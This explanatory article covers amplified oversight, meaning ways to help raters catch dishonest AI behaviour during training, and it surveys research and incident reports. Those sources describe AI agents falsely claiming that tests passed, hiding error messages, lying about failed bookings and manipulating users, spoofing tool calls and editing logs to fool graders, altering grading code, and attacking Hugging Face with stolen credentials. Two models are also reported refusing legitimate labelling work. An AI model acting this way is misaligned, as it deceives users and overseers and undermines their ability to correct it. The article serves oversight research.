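# Amplified feedback: using assisted overseers to train against dishonest and harmful model behaviour

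## What amplified feedback is and why ordinary feedback can reward lies

Amplified feedback is a method for supervising AI models during training. An overseer, the person or model whose judgment sets the reward, gets help rating what the model did. Other models may point out faults or fetch evidence, or the evaluation may be split into smaller questions. The aim is to catch lies and harmful actions that the overseer would approve if working alone. The wider research area, which also covers monitoring models after training, is called "amplified oversight" or "scalable oversight".

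Developers train most chatbots and AI agents by having people rate samples of the model's behaviour and making highly rated behaviour more common. Raters need help because they can only reward what they believe happened. Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer, to fix a bug and check that the project's tests still pass. The agent edits the code and tries to run the tests, but the test program will not start. The agent then reports that it fixed the bug and that all the tests passed. A user who reads only that message will probably rate it higher than an honest message admitting that the tests never ran.

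### How human judgments become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted slightly to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but no formula measures how helpful an answer is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to derive a reward from human comparisons. Raters watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and marked the better clip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores. Having people score every action would have taken far too much human time, so the raters gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's interactions.

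The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities best fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This allows for slips but doesn't protect against a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, because a shared mistake and a shared preference produce the same recorded choices.

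Developers now apply the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models, with raters comparing two answers to one prompt instead of two clips. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what the policy did. In their model, every course of events s has a true value G(s), the total reward that a fully informed rater would give it. The actual rater sees an observation of s, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which courses of events could have produced it. The rater then gives s a score G_obs(s), the average of G under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF recovers G_obs instead of the G that the developer wanted. The policy therefore learns to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over its own behaviour, instead of J, the average of G.

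One of their worked examples closely resembles the case of the coding agent. An agent has to install two pieces of software, and a rater judges it by a log of its commands' output. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages before they reach the log. When the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. If the rater thinks the agent is unlikely enough to hide errors, RLHF teaches it to hide them. In simulation, the agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicts.

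The general result separates two kinds of misjudgment. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's behaviour, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻ for every policy. Suppose the policy that raters score highest is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the highest score. The raters' favourite then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy wins higher ratings by increasing overestimation, and overjustification when it reduces underestimation but lowers the true value. For example, an overjustifying agent might fill the log with detail the user did not want so that a suspicious rater will believe it succeeded. The proof assumes that each state of the world always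 yields the same observation and that raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their beliefs. It does not assume that the policy intends to deceive.

A developer could leave the raters as they are and try to correct for their blind spots afterwards. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, giving the learning algorithm an exact model of what the raters believed. In three of four test cases, the algorithm found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attribute one of the three to luck. It failed in a version of the installation example where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons carry no information about how the user values the difference. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn from ratings what the raters had no chance to judge. The other approach is to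 give the overseer better information before they rate.

### From amplification to amplified oversight

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed amplification for tasks that no single person can judge, such as making economic policy or securing a large computer network. They warned that developers facing such tasks fall back on a measurable stand-in like user satisfaction, and that a model that maximises it may "maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In amplification, a human expert works with several copies of the current model. If this team solves problems better than one copy can, the model can learn from it. In their own experiments the model imitated the team's answers, but they suspected that in many important applications developers would instead use amplified feedback, where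 they learn a reward function from the team and train the model to maximise it.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, invited research proposals on the subject. Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, the text of that invitation, compares human feedback with training on an outcome such as profit. Training on profit rewards theft and falsified accounts if they raise the recorded profit. Human raters would penalise blatant theft, but a capable model might enter into financial contracts that amount to theft and are too complicated for raters to follow. If raters penalised everything they didn't understand, the model would be much less useful, and one trained on profit might outcompete it.

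One of Cotra's questions concerns a model that is rewarded in a negotiation game both for the money it obtains and for the approval of human evaluators. Lying, for example about a rival offer, brings in more money, and the evaluators cannot consistently detect the lies. The money reward therefore steadily encourages lying, while the approval reward only occasionally discourages it. Cotra asked for ways to strengthen the human feedback. Her list includes helper models that highlight contradictions or look things up, smaller sub-questions, ratings given after longer reflection, and automatic checks that discard judgments likely to be wrong.

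*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's research agenda, defines the goal precisely and calls it amplified oversight. For any single output, the feedback should be as good as a human could give if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect. Nobody can meet this standard, but researchers can aim for it. In the paper's example, expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but a second model trained to find flaws could point to a few suspicious lines that a person can judge quickly. Such a model is called a critic. Another form of help is debate, in which two models attack each other's outputs before a judge.

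Even with perfect feedback of this sort, a model can behave well on every case that an overseer rated and still pursue a different goal in situations unlike those it was trained on. Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight to address flaws in the reward itself, and other methods to address failures outside the training situations.

### Lies, honest errors and harmful actions

A model lies when it says something false that it has reason to know is false. If it had no such reason, the statement is an honest error. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not know that harm will follow. Harmful actions can accompany true statements as well as false ones, since an agent can do damage and describe the result accurately. The coding agent's message can result from a lie,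 an honest error or a harmful action, and the user reads the same words in each case.

| Case | What the agent did | What it reported | What a rater has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Tried to run the tests and got an error | All tests pass | The commands and their output |
| Honest error | Ran the tests on an outdated copy of the code, with no sign of the mix-up | All tests pass | Which copy the tests used, and what the agent could see of this |
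| Harmful action | Deleted the failing tests and ran the rest | All tests pass | The changed files, and what the user had allowed |

To recognise a lie, a rater needs to know that the claim is false and that the truth was available to the agent when it wrote the claim. In the case where the tests failed to start, the rater can check both in the command log, but often no such record exists. If a model gives a wrong answer about a drug's side effects, a rater with a medical handbook can establish the error but can't tell from the handbook whether the model knew the right answer and withheld it.

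A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers, sometimes helps overseers tell strategic misbehaviour from honest mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, says the two can be hard to tell apart when a monitor sees only actions. For example, if a model performs badly on a test, an observer could hardly tell from its actions whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. It is also unclear what counts as knowledge in a machine. Shah and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias left by training.

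The distinction matters because penalties affect lies and mistakes differently. An agent that has seen the error message can stop lying immediately by admitting the failure, but an agent that lacks the relevant fact can only become more cautious. Many experiments nevertheless measure only whether an answer is wrong, because it is much easier to look up the correct answer than to find out what the model knew. Their results are still indirect evidence about lying, because a rater who accepts wrong answers that look right will do so whether or not the model knew better.

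### When lying pays

A small calculation shows how good the overseer has to be. All the numbers in it are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The coding agent could not run the tests and has two options, a false report and an honest admission. A lie that nobody catches earns a reward of 1. Any report that the overseer flags as dishonest earns −c. An honest admission that passes without a flag earns h, which is below 1 because users prefer good news. The overseer flags a share d of the lies, the catch rate, and also a share f of the honest admissions, the false-alarm rate. On average

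lying earns (1 − d) − dc,

admitting the failure earns (1 − f)h − fc,

and lying pays whenever

d < (1 − h + f(h + c)) / (1 + c).

Suppose an honest admission earns a reward of h = 0.2 and the overseer raises no false alarms. If a caught lie earns nothing (c = 0), the overseer must catch 80 per cent of lies to remove the incentive to lie. If the penalty for a caught lie is as large as the reward for an undetected one (c = 1), the threshold falls to 40 per cent. It rises to 46 per cent if the overseer wrongly flags one honest admission in ten. A developer can also lower the threshold by rewarding honesty more. With h = 0.5, c = 1 and no false alarms, it is 25 per cent.

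Heavier penalties help only up to a point. As the penalty c grows, the threshold for deterring lies approaches f, the rate at which the overseer flags honest admissions. An overseer who flags honest admissions as often as lies therefore deters nothing, whatever the penalty, so simply making an overseer more suspicious may not improve the feedback.

The formula also treats d as fixed, but training can change it. Suppose the overseer catches 90 per cent of claims about tests that never ran, but only 20 per cent of claims that misdescribe what the tests covered. If most lies are initially of the first kind, the average catch rate is high. The agent can still earn more reward by switching to false claims about coverage, and reinforcement learning tends to find such switches because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns more. A catch rate measured before training may therefore overestimate the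 rate for the trained policy.

### What trained models do

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a fall of this kind under fairly ordinary training conditions, with small models of the time. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. They ran RLHF twice for the question-answering model, once with a general reward model trained on users' votes from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model trained on human judgments of this specific task. They lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, having found that human evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. They then paid 35 readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and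 after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program.

| Training run | Change in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
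| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points and evaluators' errors rose by 7.4 points. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. The last column shows the catch rate for wrong outputs. In both question-answering runs, it starts above the illustrative threshold of 40 per cent (h = 0.2, c = 1, no false alarms) and ends below it. The comparison is loose because Wen and colleagues counted wrong answers and did not measure what the models knew.

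In question answering, the models selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. In programming, they produced code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests while failing others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, more than reinforcement learning itself. The time limits also contributed. Three minutes is little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and overseers with more time or assistance might have done better.

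In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and it told plain lies. In one setting, the chatbot had to make bookings with a tool that returned an error, and the user could not see the tool's output. In one published example, it announced a successful restaurant reservation, a false report like the coding agent's, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. After other failed attempts, it tried to talk users out of the trip so that it would not have to admit the failure.

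The same experiments show how a lie can escape an overseer who checks only a sample. When only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from the conversation and behaved properly with the rest. Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the model did better on standard safety tests. They also had another language model filter out problematic conversations. This worked better in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The filter is a crude form of assisted oversight, so this result suggests that other forms could fail in the same way. The users were also language models, and the experimenters had designed their ratings to be exploitable. Williams and colleagues reply that a small exploitable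 minority among real users would be enough to produce the same behaviour.

Newer and far more capable models still lie in such tests, though less often. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still gives some false accounts of its work. OpenAI tested it on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, including claims of actions and checks that never happened. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such misrepresentations four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, an automated monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62 per cent of Astra's runs and 19.46 per cent of Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of misconduct, and OpenAI lists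 overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical of the milder cases.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings appear in the same system card, placed Astra in a simulated research project and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. But in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. For that reason, and because it had only three days, Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, more bluntly rejects general claims about alignment that rest on counts from mundane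 tasks.

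## Helping one rater with evidence, tools and written criticism

A developer can make the coding agent's false report riskier without new research. It can give raters more evidence, better tools and more time, wait before rating, audit some reports in depth, and punish proven lies more heavily. These measures run roughly from least to most expensive, and none works against every lie.

### Ordinary improvements, from cheap to expensive

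The obvious first thing to show the rater is the action log, which records the agent's commands and their output. Training already requires this record, so sharing it adds little work beyond reading it. Together with a list of changed files, the log exposes the lie about the tests and the deletion of failing ones. It is less useful when the agent writes a test that checks nothing and reports a pass, because the log also shows a pass. The log can include the agent's written reasoning, but rewarding or penalising that reasoning may teach the agent to write it differently.

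Agents can also falsify logs. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that over 7 per cent of some 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately spoofed to show a false command or output. All the successful cases it found were small and obvious trials of the technique. The agents worked on it because they wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. If a developer grades agents on their logs, that belief becomes correct. Many agents also edited log files they could reach, but this achieved nothing because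 a separate mechanism had recorded the transcripts that the investigators read. Logs used for training also need to be recorded by a mechanism separate from the files agents can edit.

Tools take more work, since somebody has to maintain a working copy of the project and the rater has to use it. A rater who reruns the tests learns whether they pass now. If the bug is still there, the rerun disproves the agent's claim. But if the fix happens to work, the rerun seems to confirm a claim the agent made up, and the rater can learn only from the log that the agent never ran the tests. With a search engine, as with the medical handbook, a rater can find out that a claim is false but not what information the model had.

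More time helps a rater catch lies that careful reading could expose, such as a false description of what the tests cover, which the rater can compare with the test files. It helps much less when the rater lacks knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review, compared with the ten minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

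Some lies become visible only later. If the developer postpones the rating until people have used the program for a month, a user who runs into the old bug exposes the false report, and nobody has to understand the code. The delay slows training, and after a month a failure may have several possible causes. A lie also goes unpunished if it causes no trouble, as happens whenever the tests that never ran would have passed. An agent can also hide its lie if it can influence the record of what happened, for instance by closing bug reports, much as a model trained on profit might falsify the accounts.

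In a random deep audit, experts might take one report in twenty and spend a hundred times the usual effort on it, rebuilding the agent's working environment and checking every sentence of its message. The agent must not be able to tell which reports will be audited, or it can behave well on those alone. Audits can catch complicated lies that a routine rating misses, but not lies about things that left no trace, such as whether the agent recognised a risk it failed to mention.

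Rare audits add little deterrence unless the penalty is large. Suppose routine rating catches 20 per cent of lies, and auditors examine a random 5 per cent of reports and catch every lie in them, which raises the overall catch rate to 24 per cent. By the incentive formula, with an honest admission worth 0.2 and no false alarms, lying still has the higher expected reward unless the penalty for a caught lie is at least about 2.3 times the reward for an undetected one. A heavy penalty is easy to apply, but justifying it takes proof that the model lied. The log of the failed tests supplies such proof, but where the rater can show only that a claim was wrong, the same penalty would fall on honest errors too.

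### Assisting the rater or dividing the cases

All of these measures still rely on a person's judgment, and a training run may need far more judgments than people can make carefully. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied two ways of using a model to help, defined in a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. In rater assistance, a person makes each judgment with a model's help, such as a critique of the answer. For the coding agent, an assistant might point the rater to the line of the log with the error. In hybridisation, people and models rate separately, and a rule decides whose rating counts in each case. For example, a model could rate most reports alone, and people would rate those where its confidence was low.

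Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both methods on fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users, and careful human raters established whether each sentence was accurate. The assistant, a language model with a search engine, split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of the model's confidence, and higher confidence went with higher accuracy.

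The human raters came from an online recruitment site, and the researchers had not selected them for skill in checking facts. Working alone, they were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among several of them was right 80.6 per cent of the time. The model scored 87.7 per cent. The researchers then accepted the model's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280 the model was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent. The overall gain is the share of cases that people take over, multiplied by their lead on those cases:

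280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

This brought accuracy to 89.3 per cent. People who are worse than the model overall can therefore still improve the result if the model's confidence shows where they are better. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave close to the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

Assistance was harder to get right. For the low-confidence cases, the researchers tried nine ways of displaying the assistant's work, each with a separate group of raters, while a tenth group worked without help. The assistant was less accurate on these cases than the raters it was meant to help. For the displays that differ most clearly, the table separates the sentences the assistant judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from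 unaided raters.

| What raters saw | Their accuracy when the assistant was right | Their accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
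| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters rely too much on an assistant if its mistakes make them do worse than they would have done alone. This happened when raters saw the assistant's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, even though they had read several warnings that it could mislead them. The full explanation helped most when the assistant was right but did clear harm when it was wrong, so there was no significant improvement overall. Shah and colleagues had described the danger as raters being "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation and then always deferring. In an earlier talk, Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explained how higher average accuracy can hide such harm.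 In training, this harm can matter more than the average, because a policy earns reward by producing whatever errors the assistant endorses.

Of the nine displays, only the search results with selected quotations helped raters when the assistant was right without measurably harming their accuracy when it was wrong. Raters with this help reached 73.3 per cent accuracy across all low-confidence cases, the only significant gain. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound and useful even where the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. For the coding agent, the comparable display would quote the log's error message and leave the rater to decide whether the report was honest.

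The researchers then collected enough ratings with this display to take majority votes. People were right on 84.5 per cent of the low-confidence cases, and the combined system reached 91.3 per cent, against 89.3 without assistance. Practice may explain part of that difference, because the assisted raters could include people from the earlier rounds. When the researchers later returned to the same pool, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent over the whole set, and the combined system reached 90.3 per cent with unassisted ratings. The quotations did not measurably help these practised raters, and the display with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A developer who tests a form of help only once, on beginners, may therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

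Dividing the cases also limits how many errors better help for raters can remove. By the figures above, the model was right on roughly 92 per cent of the sentences it rated alone, which means about 125 mistakes. The assisted people made about 43 on theirs. So about three quarters of the remaining errors were in cases that no person reviewed. The sentences in this experiment came from finished models and did not change. A policy in training could learn to write falsehoods that the model rater accepts with high confidence, and the division rule would then keep those reports away from people.

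Some readers would let models do all the rating once the models are good enough. Bridgers and colleagues called people "definitionally" more accurate than AI about human preferences, and a commenter on their post objected that people contradict themselves and answer differently in different settings. The commenter argued that an AI good at predicting people could forecast what a review committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word, but replied that someone would still have to check whether the forecasts were right. Jain and colleagues add that a capable model might sabotage the rating process. The dispute matters less for the coding agent, because whether the tests ran doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the risk of sabotage still applies.

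### Critics that write down what is wrong

A rater given a search result still has to notice the problem, while a critic points it out, for example by explaining that the third command failed, so the claim about the tests cannot be true. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained early critics at OpenAI on summaries of short texts. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In a published example, a model placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that this kingdom was in a video game. A rater who missed the omission on a first reading can still check the critique against the text quickly.

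People wrote summaries and critiques, judged whether answers contained flaws and whether critiques were valid, and rewrote answers in response to critiques. A single model was trained to imitate all of this work, so the critic had the same abilities as the model that wrote the answers. When asked for a critique, it always produced one, even if the answer was perfect. Two scores were used to limit this problem. One estimated whether the answer had any flaw, and could be used to decide whether to request a critique. The other estimated whether a finished critique was valid and helpful.

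People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone, and most of the additional flaws came directly from the model's suggestions. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a known flaw. Assisted raters found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often. Finding these flaws is closer to catching lies than ordinary error-finding is, because the writer knew what was wrong and tried to hide it. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and were generally better at criticising their own answers, although those answers were harder to fault.

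Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones with its ability to explain what was wrong. They found no clear evidence that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. In the coding agent's case, a critic could give the false report a low score but name no fault that the rater can confirm, so the rater would have to take the score on trust or ignore it.

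McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic for code. So that people could reward good critiques of code they did not fully understand, the researchers had contractors plant the bugs. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also tried the bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug they should have identified. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

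A final step controlled the length of the critiques. For each piece of code, the system sampled 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique objects to, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. With a larger λ, the system picks longer critiques. These tend to cover more real problems, but they also contain more trivial complaints and more bugs that do not exist.

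CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who rated critiques without knowing their source preferred the model's to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs and 63 per cent of the time on ChatGPT's own errors. The natural errors are more relevant to ordinary use, but a rater had already noticed them, which tends to make them easier to catch. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless and confirmed hundreds of errors, even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

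The experiment also gave contractors the critic's critique as a draft, which they could edit, delete from or add to. These pairs wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was removing bad comments. Jain and colleagues cite the study as a case where the pair could not exceed the model's own performance. That is a fair description of bugs caught, but McAleese and colleagues claim that the pair achieved a better balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones. A critic adjusted to invent as few bugs as the pair would, they report, have caught fewer real ones. This matters for training because an invented bug can become a false alarm against an honest report.

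These two studies used models that are now outdated, and their results depend on faults that people designed. A contractor who plants a bug tries to fool a critic three times, whereas a policy in training may make millions of attempts and receives reward whenever one succeeds.

### Training the assistants with assistance

A critic that helps people judge code could also help them judge a better assistant. This is the idea of recursive reward modelling, one of several proposals from 2018 that Saunders and colleagues give as the background to their work. Suppose the coding agent now writes whole applications, too large for a rater with a simple critic to assess. The developer could proceed in stages:

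1. People without help rate short critiques of individual log entries, for instance whether an error message really contradicts a claim. A first assistant trains on their ratings.
2. People use this assistant to rate longer reviews, such as an account of everything the agent did to the test files. A second assistant trains on these assisted ratings.
3. People use both assistants to rate the agent's complete application and its final report. These ratings become the agent's reward.

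At every stage a person makes the judgment, and a reward model learns to predict it. The scheme works only if judging the help is easier than judging the task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug, which is easier to verify after someone points it out than to find.

Experience with CriticGPT only partly supports this assumption. Contractors agreed more about the quality of a critique when they had a description of the actual bug. They agreed less when they rated critiques of code with no planted bugs, and critics trained on such data performed worse. McAleese and colleagues note that raters may struggle to check an obscure claim in a critique and may not notice an important problem that the critique omits. Planting bugs solves this for training a critic on code. In a recursive scheme, someone would have to plant faults at every level, including in long reviews written by assistants.

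One assistant's mistakes can also be passed on to the next. If the first assistant overlooks tests that check nothing, people who rely on it will give high ratings to reviews by the second assistant that overlook them too. The second assistant then learns to omit the problem, and the agent can earn full reward for empty tests even after two assistants have examined its work. Adding a level helps only if the new assistant, or the person using it, notices something that was missed at the level below.

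### Models that read whole transcripts

The critic models of 2022 and 2024 commented on a summary or a block of code. By 2026, researchers were giving models complete records of an agent's work, which can run to millions of tokens. The rater no longer reads the same material as the model and has to decide how much to trust the model's report.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how accurate such readers are. They gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two older models transcripts of agents working on test tasks, which human reviewers at METR had labelled for misbehaviour in 2025. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest readers caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats the scoring of its task, and about 80 per cent of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one transcript, OpenAI's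 o3 model had altered the function that graded its program so that every submission passed, and all the readers flagged this as cheating. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

When misbehaviour is rare, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose 10 in 1,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. A reader with these rates flags 8 of them, along with about 50 that do not, so a developer who penalised every flagged run would be wrong about six times out of seven. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The materials differ too much to calculate a rate of progress by comparing their figures with those for CriticGPT. The figures do show that model readers can now handle the kind of record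 in which the coding agent's lie would appear. But where the labels depend on what human reviewers noticed, a reader gets no credit for finding something the reviewers missed.

METR had to rely heavily on such readers when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked through about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered the analysis of the messages. Few developers could spend that much on every sample in a training run.

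The analysis agents made several kinds of mistake. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A first search for deception missed the spoofed tool calls, which a more specific search later found in at least 96 cases. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of which was hard to follow and often did not put the most important findings first.

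GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one incident, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might even have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. An overseer who rated the attacker's honesty from these summaries would probably have been too lenient. The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent had misled them on purpose, but could not rule it out. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

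The investigators checked what they could against independent records. To check whether their transcripts were complete, they drew 100 random messages and had an agent search for the exact action that produced each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages and identified only the likely author for six more. Such results depend heavily on the searcher. In an earlier search, on a smaller set of transcripts, METR identified who wrote 3 out of 15 messages about the attack, and a more thorough search by OpenAI identified who wrote 6.

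They tested their reconstruction of when each action happened by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Because this test was weighted towards stretches with many known times, they also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes of them.

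Such checks work for questions with a recorded answer, such as who wrote a message and when. No such record shows whether an agent meant to deceive someone, so the investigators had to read excerpts themselves, usually ones that an analysis agent had selected. The excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that people could not have done a comparable investigation of so much material in the time available.

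## Splitting an evaluation into smaller questions

METR's investigators found it hard to check a model's account of a very long transcript. Decomposition replaces an evaluation like this with many smaller questions whose answers a person can check, such as a question about a single command. An overseer then combines the answers into a verdict.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, the scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, uses decomposition repeatedly to build a stronger model from a weaker one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. One round has four steps:

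1. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and writes smaller questions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of M answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question, which is the output of Amp(M).
4. The developer trains M on this result, so that one copy learns to do what the person and the copies did together.

The next round starts with the improved model, so the smaller questions can be harder. Suppose the first model answers as well as one person, the person always asks five smaller questions, and training works perfectly. After one round, the model matches a team of six people, one who splits the question and five who answer the parts. After two rounds it matches 31 people, and after three rounds 156. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would approach an endless tree of people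 consulting one another, known as HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). To save human time, the developer can let M take the person's place in some cases, for instance when M is confident.

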